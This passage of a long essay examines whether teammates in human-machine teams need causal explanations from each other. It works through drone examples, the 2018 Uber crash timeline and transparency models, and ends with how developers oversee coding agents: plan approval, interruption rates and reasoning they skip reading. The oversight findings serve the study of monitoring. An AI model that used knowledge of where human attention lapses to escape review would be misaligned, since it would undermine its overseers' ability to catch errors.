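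An operator who didn't know the rule couldn't tell from the same two facts whether the battery had anything to do with the return, or what a drone with a bigger battery would do. So the forecast does require causal knowledge, but the listener may already have it from training, manuals or months of working with the machine. This is a serious problem for the last step of the argument, which goes from a need for causal knowledge to a need for causal explanation between teammates.

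People also act on each other's conclusions without hearing a causal explanation. Lawless and colleagues describe how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer monitoring satellite data on 26 September 1983, saw a warning on his screen that the United States had launched missiles. Petrov told the duty officer it was a false alarm, and the duty officer passed the message up the chain of command without asking for an explanation. Petrov was right, since sunlight reflected on clouds had triggered the warning. His message reduced the duty officer's uncertainty only because the officer trusted him. If Petrov had been wrong, nobody else could have spotted the mistake from his report, because it gave no reasons.

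Explanation has more to offer when the listener's model is out of date. Suppose that the drone has had a software update, and the operator has heard a rumour that it now returns whenever it rains. The operator puts the chance that this is true at one half. The drone comes back from a rainy valley and reports a low battery, rain and no threat. These facts don't settle the rumour, because the low battery would have brought the drone home either way. If a second drone with the same software flies into the same rain, the probability that it returns is

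(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6

Here the word "because" does make a difference. If the drone adds that it returned because of the battery and would otherwise have flown on through the rain, the figure falls to 0.2. If it says that the rain alone would have sent it back, the figure rises to 1. The facts about the flight are the same in both cases. What the operator learns from the explanation is the drone's rule. (When two causes are present and either would have been enough, it takes some care to say what "the cause" is, and Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed a formal definition for such cases.)

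A machine that learns from experience can change its behavior repeatedly without anyone telling its operator, and even its designers may be unable to state the rules it follows. Training can't fully prepare operators for rules the machine hasn't learned yet. AI agents that change between sessions present the same problem.

The case for causal explanations is less clear when the machine is merely new. An operator who has never used the drone can learn from "I returned because my battery was low" that low batteries send it home, but not that threats do too. Learning all the rules this way would require seeing every kind of return, and the operator might see a return caused by a threat last. A short briefing before the first flight would be quicker and safer. It would still convey causal knowledge, but as general rules rather than as an explanation of a particular action.

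Even a true explanation can mislead if it stops too early. Suppose the first drone's battery ran low because of a strong headwind in the valley. The second drone will meet the same wind, so its battery will probably run low too, and the reassuring figure of 0.20 is wrong. The operator was correctly told about the low battery but also needed to know about the wind, because it affects both drones. How far back an explanation should go depends on what the listener is about to do. An engineer choosing a new battery would also want to know about the wind, while an operator who only has to clear the landing pad doesn't need a causal explanation.

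The argument supports a narrower claim than Lawless's. Teammates need causal knowledge of one another whenever they plan for conditions they have not seen before. They need explanations from one another when that knowledge is missing or out of date and they cannot get it in time any other way.

### Does the claim depend on the entropy theory?

Lawless presents the demand for causal explanation as part of a physics of teams called interdependence theory. Its central quantity is entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder or uncertainty. In the theory, a team whose members fit together well produces little entropy in its own structure, so it has more energy left for the task. A team in conflict spends its energy on itself. For two teammates, A and B, Lawless writes the condition for a good fit as

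S(A and B together) ≤ S(A) + S(B)

The 2022 article adds a trade-off, modelled on the uncertainty principle in quantum physics:

Δ(structure) × Δ(performance) ≈ C

Here Δ stands for uncertainty in the entropy that the team's structure or its performance produces, and C is a constant. If one uncertainty shrinks, the other has to grow.

The claim about explanation doesn't follow from these formulas, which contain no term for a cause, a message or a listener. Two rowers who have trained together for years may fit together very well without explaining anything to each other during a race. Lawless introduced the claim in 2020 as a generalisation from case studies, including the *McCain* collision and Tesla's trouble with its factory robots. The 2022 article says that interdependence theory leads to the need for a two-way causal language, but it doesn't derive this.

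The formula for a good fit also can't distinguish good teams from bad ones if S is entropy as Claude Shannon defined it for information, because the inequality then holds for any two parties. Two drones that always crash together satisfy it, and so do two that cooperate. Identifying good teams requires a different definition of entropy and a way to measure it in a working team.

Lawless, Sofge and colleagues (2023), in *Interdisciplinary approaches to the structure and performance of interdependent autonomous human machine teams*, conceded that the trade-off "may be a mathematical cul-de-sac", although they considered their tests successful and had applied the trade-off to subjects from deception to company mergers. The latest version of the theory, *Toward tunable advantages of quantum-like teams* (2026), draws its evidence from mergers, a dispute between two US agencies over tanks of radioactive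 waste, and national statistics. In a sample made up mostly of the world's ten largest economies, countries where starting a business took fewer days tended to have a higher GDP per person (a correlation of −0.75). These figures come from countries rather than human-machine teams, and they don't measure explanation.

Lawless also holds that nobody can break a good team's performance down into its members' contributions, which is in tension with the demand for explanation. If that is right, a drone might be able to explain why it turned back, but not how much its decision contributed to the mission's success. The two ideas are compatible because teammates mostly need the first kind of explanation, but teammates would be limited in what they could learn from each other afterward.

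The argument from prediction therefore does not depend on the entropy theory. Even if the theory turned out to be correct, it would not show that teammates have to explain themselves.

### Can machines reason about causes now?

Under Lawless's claim, machines would have to do something that Pearl thought they couldn't. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* (2018), Pearl wrote that learning systems worked almost entirely statistically and could not reason about interventions or the past. Pearl and Mackenzie put the machines of the time on the lowest rung of the ladder of causation, except in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess. In 2022, Lawless likewise wrote that machines could not yet explain themselves in real time.

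This is out of date as a description of what machines can do. Given the drone's rules in plain English, a current language model can work out the figures in the table, answer the question about a fully charged battery, and explain why a drone that someone has recalled is not evidence of a threat. Those tasks cover all three rungs. Language models that work as programming agents also make their own interventions. When a program fails, the agent can change one line, rerun the program, and check whether the fault is gone.

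Pearl's mathematical point still stands. Even a more powerful learning system could not tell from the logs of paired drones whether the second drone copies the first. But language models have other sources of information. Their training text is full of causal statements by people who learned them through experiments and everyday experience, and an agent with tools can run an experiment itself. Pearl argued that learning machines would need a model of reality to guide them. It is still hard to tell how far language models have built one from text, and how far they rely on the similarity between a new question and old ones.

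Questions with invented rules test a model's causal reasoning better than ordinary questions about batteries and drones, because these topics are common in its training text. If a drone returns only when its battery is full, for example, familiar associations lead to the wrong answer, and the model has to use the given rule to answer correctly. Changing the names and the order of the facts is also a useful check, since neither should affect the answer.

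The recent literature on teams only partly accounts for machines that people can question. *Toward tunable advantages of quantum-like teams* discusses automatic systems that make trains safer or recover a fighter aircraft after its pilot has lost consciousness, and notes that people can't ask such systems what they are thinking or planning. That is true of a recovery system, but an AI agent built on a language model will give a fluent answer to the same question.

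A language model's explanation may be wrong even if it reasons about causes flawlessly. On a drone, the software that decides to turn back and the language model that talks to the operator may be separate programs. If the language model receives only the information that the battery is low and the drone is on its way home, then, much like the operator, it can infer the most probable cause but can't determine which condition triggered the return.

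## Would an explanation from the car have prevented the 2018 Uber death?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was driving itself. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down. William Lawless uses the crash as the main case study in his 2022 article, so it is a fair test of the claim that teammates must explain themselves in causal terms.

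### What the software detected

The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. To predict an object's path, the software first classified it as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then combined the usual goal for that class, such as driving along a lane, with the object's earlier positions.

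This design had two serious faults. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated it as new. The software also had no built-in assumption that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction and action |
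|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar, which measures distance with laser light) | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
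| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
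| 0.02 | | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | | The operator brakes |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not sound an alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision within its braking limit. It couldn't, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

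Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed information about the car, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time.

### Lawless's two readings

Lawless and colleagues wrote their 2019 article before the final report came out, and relied on the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2018). According to that report, the car first detected the pedestrian about 6 seconds before impact and determined that it needed emergency braking at 1.3 seconds before impact. They concluded that the car had performed appropriately, but that nobody had programmed it to share the information it had, which it could have done almost five seconds before the operator became aware of the situation.

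The final report doesn't support the idea that an explanation from the car would have prevented the death. In terms of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, the software had detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact (perception), but it had not identified the object (comprehension) or correctly predicted its path (projection). Even the preliminary report mentioned that the software's classification of the object kept changing. The software didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Before then, the car could have reported an object but not a danger.

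By 2022 Lawless had the final report, and *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* repeats most of the report's timeline. Lawless now attributed the accident to a lack of interdependence between car and operator. On this account, the car had not detected that its operator had become complacent, so it did not stop safely.

This reading fits the evidence better. Uber's design relied on the operator to act during the second when the car suppressed braking, yet the car followed the same braking rule whether or not anyone was watching the road. However, on this reading the car lacked information about the operator, which gives little support to the idea that the car needed to explain itself.

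### Could a message have arrived in time?

A message could have prevented the collision only if Vasquez had braked soon enough after it. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site, which means no later than about 2 seconds before impact. This estimate seems cautious, because at the deceleration police calculated for the car on that road (0.92 g), it could stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.1 seconds. The last chance to stop was therefore between 2 and 1.1 seconds before impact.

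*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the time from an automated car's request to take over until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. It cites an average of 2.72 seconds across earlier studies, whose individual means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment with urgent situations, drivers who had been watching a video took between 1.88 and 2.42 seconds on average, depending on the type of warning. Takeovers reported by four manufacturers averaged 1.14 seconds. Vasquez had taken 3 seconds to respond to an alert earlier in the trip, although that alert may not have been urgent.

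These averages make takeovers look safer than they are, because some drivers take much longer than the mean. The danger also doesn't end when the driver first acts. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined 2,031 takeovers on real roads in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system disengaged than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

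The table compares four possible messages. The last column runs from the NTSB's cautious limit to the later one calculated above.

| Message | Earliest time before impact | Time left to begin full braking |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown object ahead" | 5.2 s | 3.2 to 4.1 s |
| A chime after the operator has looked down for three seconds | 3.0 s | 1.0 to 1.9 s |
| Volvo's own collision warning, which was inactive | 2.5 s | 0.5 to 1.4 s |
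| "Collision imminent" | 1.2 s | 0 to 0.1 s |

The one-second delay made the alert useless, but removing the delay from the alert alone would have given the operator only 1.2 seconds' warning, too little time to stop. Even a driver who reacted in 0.69 seconds, the fastest average in the review, would have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 mph.

### An earlier warning

"Unknown object ahead" is the most promising message because it would have left the driver 3.2 seconds, which is longer than the average takeover time. Drivers also keep most of the extra time that an earlier warning gives them. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), each additional second of lead time generally lengthens the response by only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

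But a driver who gets a request to take over knows what to do, while Vasquez, given this message, would still have had to find the object and decide whether it mattered. At 5.2 seconds before impact the car was still finishing the curve, and the NTSB thought even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until 3.9 seconds before impact. From then, the driver would have had between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds to recognise the danger and brake.

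The message would also have had to be rare enough for an operator to take it seriously. If the software had reported an unknown object once a minute, Vasquez would have heard about 30 reports before the one about Herzberg. Liang and colleagues cite a warning that drivers may treat early takeover requests as false alarms. Uber's engineers had faced the same problem with braking and chose to suppress the braking. An early status report might have saved Herzberg, but only if the software could have distinguished her from the many harmless objects it also failed to classify.

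A causal explanation at that moment could have made things worse. If the car had explained why it wasn't slowing down, it would have reported that the object was stationary or in another lane, and not in its path. This would have accurately described the software's reasoning, but the software's prediction was wrong, and an operator who trusted it would have had less reason to look up.

A deeper explanation could have revealed the fault, which was that the software kept reclassifying the object and losing its earlier positions each time. That would have helped an engineer with time to investigate, but the operator had only seconds and needed to know that someone was in the road. The NTSB also ruled out a lack of knowledge about the automated system as a factor in the crash. Vasquez had completed training that covered the system's limitations, and had since driven the route 73 times in autonomous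 mode.

### A confidence display or a watchful car

A display showing how confident the software was in its classification would have helped only if Vasquez, the operator, had looked at it, and she was looking at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet. A sound or vibration would have been more likely to get her attention. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request.

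An attentive operator would have needed the display less. In a test four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car slowly could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet. But an operator who sees a pedestrian still doesn't know whether the car will brake. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so an attentive operator might have waited for the car to act. A display showing that the car planned to continue without braking for her could have led the operator to intervene sooner. The display would have needed accurate information about the car's next action, but not about its cause.

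The car could also have monitored the operator, but its inward-facing camera only recorded her. According to the *Preliminary Report*, Volvo's function for detecting driver alertness was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. The recordings show that Vasquez was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

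If a chime had sounded three seconds into the operator's final glance, she would have had 1.0 to 1.9 seconds to begin braking, which is probably too little. A chime would have been more useful earlier in the drive. On the first loop of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. A car that responded to glances like that could have warned her repeatedly, alerted a supervisor or stopped before Herzberg stepped into the road. After the crash, Uber installed a system that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

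### What the NTSB blamed

The strongest alternative to a message was automatic braking. The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off when Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. With no response from the driver, automatic braking 1.4 seconds before impact avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

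The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British research centre, reproduced the conditions on a closed course, where the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Neither system had to explain anything to the driver.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But it described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Uber had done too little to guard against this. Supervisors rarely reviewed the camera recordings, and about five months before the crash the company had replaced its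 two-person crews with single operators.

The NTSB traced these failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

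People may be too ready to blame the human in such cases. Joseph Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* reports experiments in which people eligible for jury service judged accidents after a machine handed control to a person. They put most of the fault on the person, even when that person had little chance of doing better, but divided it equally when one human handed over to another. Vasquez's case is less clear, since she probably could have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road.

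### Who could have used a causal explanation?

Uber's engineers could use an explanation of the car's behaviour to fix its software. After the crash, they changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, to expect pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks, and to brake without the one-second delay. They also worked with Volvo to keep the carmaker's emergency braking active. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

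The engineers could have discovered these faults before the fatal crash. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and operators routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. An explanation of why the software kept losing track of such people would have been useful to the engineers months earlier, when they still had time to fix the software.

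## What should be explained about the past, the present and the future, and when?

The Uber crash showed that the value of an explanation depends on its timing. Human factors researchers disagree about how much a machine should explain while it is working and how much it should leave for a quieter moment.

### Show it now or explain it later?

The National Academies distinguish display transparency from explainability. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time view of what the system is doing, which supports situation awareness in the moment. Explainability provides the logic or factors behind an action, usually afterward, and improves the operator's mental model for next time. Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, describes display transparency as "current and prospective" and explainable AI as "primarily retrospective".

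Endsley favours the display partly because learning systems change. In *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) points out that developers may update them every month, week or day. Operators whose mental models are out of date need to see what the machine is about to do. Drivers and pilots also have little time to read a justification. The National Academies committee largely agreed. It expected operators in fast-moving situations to rely mainly on the display, and thought explanations could directly affect a decision only when people had time to absorb them.

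The distinction is not strict, because Endsley's list of what an operator needs to understand in real time includes why the system is acting as it is. A drone's display can give a causal explanation in three words, such as "returning: low battery", so only longer explanations have to wait.

Christopher Miller, another human factors researcher, thinks that even the display may give people too much to follow. People often introduce automation because they have more work than they can handle. If they have to follow everything the machine is doing and why, they lose much of the time the machine was supposed to save, and they may miss something else. Sometimes the information can't get through because an enemy is jamming the radio or a spacecraft is too far away. Miller therefore proposes moving most of this information to training and planning before the mission and to debriefing afterwards.

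A shared plan can replace a lot of communication. Suppose a drone is due to fly up a valley for 30 minutes, take photographs for 40 minutes and then return. Fifteen minutes in, the operator knows roughly where the drone is, why it is there and what it will do next without receiving a message. The drone only needs to report departures from the plan.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the operator has to interpret silence. Say there is a 5% chance that the drone has left its plan by a certain checkpoint, and a 10% chance that the radio is down regardless. If the operator hears nothing, the probability that the drone has left its plan is

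(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 0.005

or about half a percent, so silence is reassuring. But whatever forces a drone off its plan may also knock out its radio. If that happens half the time, the figure is 2.6%. If it happens every time, the figure stays at 5% and silence tells the operator nothing. A regular signal confirming that the radio works would help, at little cost in attention.

The evidence for debriefing is stronger, at least for people. A 2013 meta-analysis by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli, covering 46 samples and 2,136 participants, found that debriefs improved effectiveness by about 25% on average. The same gain may not carry over to human-machine teams, because people can change what they do after a debrief but a machine can't unless someone updates it.

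Endsley's 2019 slides use the Boeing 737 MAX 8 as an example. Software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A cockpit warning was supposed to appear when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, but it didn't work on most of the aircraft, which supports Endsley's emphasis on the display. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the first crew had no mental model of it, which supports Miller's emphasis on preparation. Boeing had told airlines about the software by the time of the second crash, but that crew still could not save the aircraft.

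An experiment could settle part of the dispute. It would give operators the same information before, during or after a mission, under light and heavy workloads, and have the machine depart from its plan in some missions but not others. It would also have to measure how well people did their other tasks, because that is where Miller expects the cost to show up. Miller complains that studies of transparent displays have mostly relied on people's own ratings of their workload, which may miss it. The National Academies left the question open and asked for answers specific to each kind of operation, including whether machines should provide information continuously or on demand. (On-demand information sounds like an easy compromise, but Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that letting operators choose the level of transparency made them no more accurate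 than a fixed level.)

My guess at the outcome would depend on one variable above all, how often the machine does something that nobody planned for.

### Chen's transparency model

The best-known answer to what a display should contain comes from Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, who proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model in 2014. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe the original model and extend it. Each level supports one of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

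- **Level 1** is what the agent is doing and wants: its current state, goals, intentions and plans.
- **Level 2** is why: its reasoning, including the constraints it considered when planning.
- **Level 3** is what it expects: future states, likely consequences, the chance of success, and how uncertain all of this is.

Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen's are independent. A designer can show a forecast without the reasoning behind it.

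One project applied the model to a simulated robot "mule" that carries supplies for an infantry squad. At level 1, the robot's display shows its location, its destination, its remaining resources and its estimate of what the soldiers are doing. Level 2 adds the main "motivator" behind its current action, such as saving time or saving resources. Level 3 adds its predicted resource use and arrival time. The designers used icons for much of this so that soldiers could take it in at a glance.

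An icon for "time" shows a soldier that the robot is short of time, but not whether it would have taken the safer path with ten more minutes. The display identifies a cause, but not how much that cause would have to change to alter the robot's choice. More detail doesn't always help, though. In a convoy experiment, giving a reason for a route change ("dense fog ahead") helped people who knew little about the alternative route, but adding how old the information was cancelled the benefit.

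The model also barely covers the past. It includes an agent's record of performance only as a guide to the agent's limitations, and none of its levels covers what the agent did an hour ago.

By 2018 Chen and colleagues thought that information should also flow from person to machine. In their extended model, both sides share their goals, reasoning and expectations, and keep each other informed about who is responsible for what. The person can also correct the agent at any level. Suppose a planning agent sends a convoy the long way round because it has a bridge recorded as damaged, while the operator knows that engineers repaired the bridge that morning. If the display shows that the bridge is the reason for the detour, the operator can tell the agent to ignore that constraint. An operator who sees only the route may never realise that there is anything to correct.

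This is a good argument for giving some reasons in real time, and it counts against Miller's position. A debrief would reveal the mistake, but only after the convoy had made the detour. The team could not have caught it during planning if the repair was finished after the briefing.

Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Team Cognition*, propose a display that combines the two approaches. They note that Chen's model lacks guidance on how best to highlight changes. Their display, called "goal terrain", is a picture of the team's plan that marks where events have departed from it and how this affects the chance of success. In their example, a scout team is clearing a road before a convoy arrives and finds several suspicious packages instead of one. The display would show the extra risk and delay, and offer alternatives such as slowing the convoy or sending more help. In 2023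 the display was still a concept with a rough drawing.

### One decision in three tenses

Suppose a supply robot like the mule is due to meet a squad at 14:00. The direct track crosses a ford, and the robot's software prevents it from entering water deeper than 40 cm. At 13:10 the robot measures a depth of 60 cm and takes a longer path along a ridge.

| Tense | What the robot could report | What the squad could do with it |
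|---|---|---|
| Past | "I left the track at 13:10 because the ford was 60 cm deep. At 40 cm or less I would have crossed and arrived at 14:00." | Check the depth measurement, or ask for a different limit |
| Present | "I am on the ridge path because the ford is too deep." | Stop looking for the robot on the track |
| Future | "I expect to arrive between 14:20 and 14:40. If the ridge path is blocked too, I will go back to the start." | Move the meeting point, or make the water last |

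All three reports involve the same cause but need different amounts of detail. The exact limit is important to someone who might change it, but it hardly matters to a thirsty soldier. The future report needs a range and a condition, because the squad couldn't judge from "14:30" alone how much to rely on that time or what could go wrong.

The tense of an explanation also doesn't determine when someone should give it. At the morning briefing, the squad could have learned that the robot would take the ridge if the ford was deeper than 40 cm. The word "ridge" over the radio would then have been enough at 13:10. A soldier who takes over the radio at 13:30, however, needs the report on the past immediately, during the mission. So does van Diggelen's base commander when the drones detect an anomaly. A rule that saves explanations of the past for later and gives only explanations of the present immediately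 misses such cases.

### Plans for approval

AI agents that write software now commonly explain the future, the present and the past. They can propose a plan and wait for approval, show their steps and some of their reasoning as they work, and summarise their changes at the end. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they configured the agent before giving it a task, planned with it, monitored it and reviewed its work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the results may strongly reflect one company's habits.

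People seem to engage more with plans than with requests made during the work. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission for individual actions. This doesn't prove that they read the plans more carefully, because most individual actions are harmless and a plan contains more to disagree with.

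The gap does fit with what people choose to decide for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This gives Miller some support, because a plan mostly concerns the decisions that people keep for themselves, and they see it before the agent has changed anything.

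### Progress reports during the work

Few people could read everything an agent writes. In the same sessions, Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per prompt, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

People therefore skip a lot of it. In the interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several practitioners said they did not always read the reasoning an agent showed, because it took too much time or attention or there was too much of it. One who had three hours to deliver a piece of work said they weren't going to read anything. Another thought that following the agent too closely defeated the purpose of having one. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which began with a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that lapses in effective oversight often happened without the user noticing.

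Miller's argument was about operators who are too busy to read. These programmers could usually pause the agent for as long as they liked, but they still skipped its reasoning, so attention seems to be scarce even without time pressure.

How often people interrupt an agent is a rough measure of whether they are watching it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's prompts) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely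 exist anywhere else* gave the increase in interruptions less weight, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Neither reading establishes how closely people watch the agent. Someone who approves each action in advance has less need to interrupt, so a switch to automatic approval could raise the interruption rate even if people monitor no more closely. A user can also follow every line and find no reason to interrupt. The stated reasons for interrupting are more informative. The most common, at 32% of interruptions, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, which requires some idea of what the agent is doing. Another 17% were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

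The agent can also decide when to ask for the user's attention. Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches. Such a question may be more useful than a running commentary because the user's answer can still change the result. But asking at the right time depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

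Many experienced users seem to want occasional updates from an agent rather than silence or constant commentary. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only if something risky or unexpected happened. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which describes an interface that shows how an agent's changes affect a program's structure, likewise argues that showing relevant information at the right time matters more for oversight than showing more information. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) lists how much communication people can handle before their judgement suffers as an open question.

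### Explanations after the work

A summary at the end has to help people check the result and keep their understanding of the project up to date, and both are difficult. The developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues had trouble reviewing code that agents had written, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In the survey for *Hedwig*, 13 of 21 users worried about subtle bugs getting through review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. The second worry is about the user's mental model, which is what the National Academies thought explanations after the fact were for.

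*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* suggests tailoring the summary to the task. For a program that processes data, the summary might be a short file that describes the key steps, including how the agent handled missing values. A reviewer who knows the data can judge that choice without reading the code.

Military teams use a more thorough procedure, the after-action review, in which they go over recordings of a mission and sort errors into failures of perception, decision or execution. The same categories apply to the supply robot. It may have misjudged the depth of the ford (perception), followed an overly cautious limit (decision), or slipped on the ridge (execution), and each error would need a different repair.

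*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) adapts this procedure for a person and an AI agent who have 15 minutes to build a house together in the video game Minecraft. The system records both players' views and logs events such as changes in position, inventory and action. Afterwards, the person can replay the videos and question GPT-4, a language model that answers from the logs and from notes on how the agent works.

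One of the two agents follows a decision tree, a set of explicit rules that depend on how much of the house is finished and what the human is doing. The log records which branch was active at each event, so if the person asks why the agent went to fetch wood, GPT-4 can look up the rule that sent it there. The other agent uses a language model to turn instructions into actions and has no such tree. Its log can show what it was told and what it did, but not the rule it followed, so explaining its choices requires another source. Whether to believe the agent's own account is a separate problem.

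### What official texts require

Regulators have addressed parts of this question, though they differ in how much attention they give to timing. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain. This leaves much of the explaining to people, and the directive doesn't require a weapon to explain its actions while it is operating.

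The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for before, during and after a system's use. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that cover their capabilities and limitations, which people can read beforehand. Article 14 covers oversight during use, when the people responsible must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role afterwards. These people are usually not the system's teammates, and the Act excludes purely military uses. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Dhanorkar and colleagues object that such frameworks assume oversight is feasible without examining what it looks like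 in practice.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to the concerns of team researchers. *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) describes EASA's three levels of AI. Level 1 assists a human, level 2 works in a team with a human, and level 3 is advanced automation. EASA divides level 2 into cooperation and collaboration. In its 2024 concept paper, which is guidance rather than law, EASA expects shared situation awareness only in collaboration, where the human and the system pursue a common goal and can reassign tasks as they go. EASA also distinguishes the explanations that crews need during operations from those that engineers and investigators need during development or after a flight. It asks developers to decide when an explanation will be available, based on the urgency of the situation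 and the user's needs.

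## How can a machine find the causes of its own actions and state them?

A drone whose rules were written by engineers can explain an early return by recording which rule triggered it. A drone that learned its behaviour through training has no list of rules to consult, so its designers must first decide what counts as a cause and then find another way to identify what caused a particular return.

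### When is something a cause?

In law, the usual test of a cause is whether the event would have happened without it. The test works for a drone that turned back from a valley with a low battery and no threats around, since it would have flown on with a full battery. But suppose there was also a threat. The drone would then have returned if either the low battery or the threat had been absent, so neither passes the test and the return seems to have had no cause.

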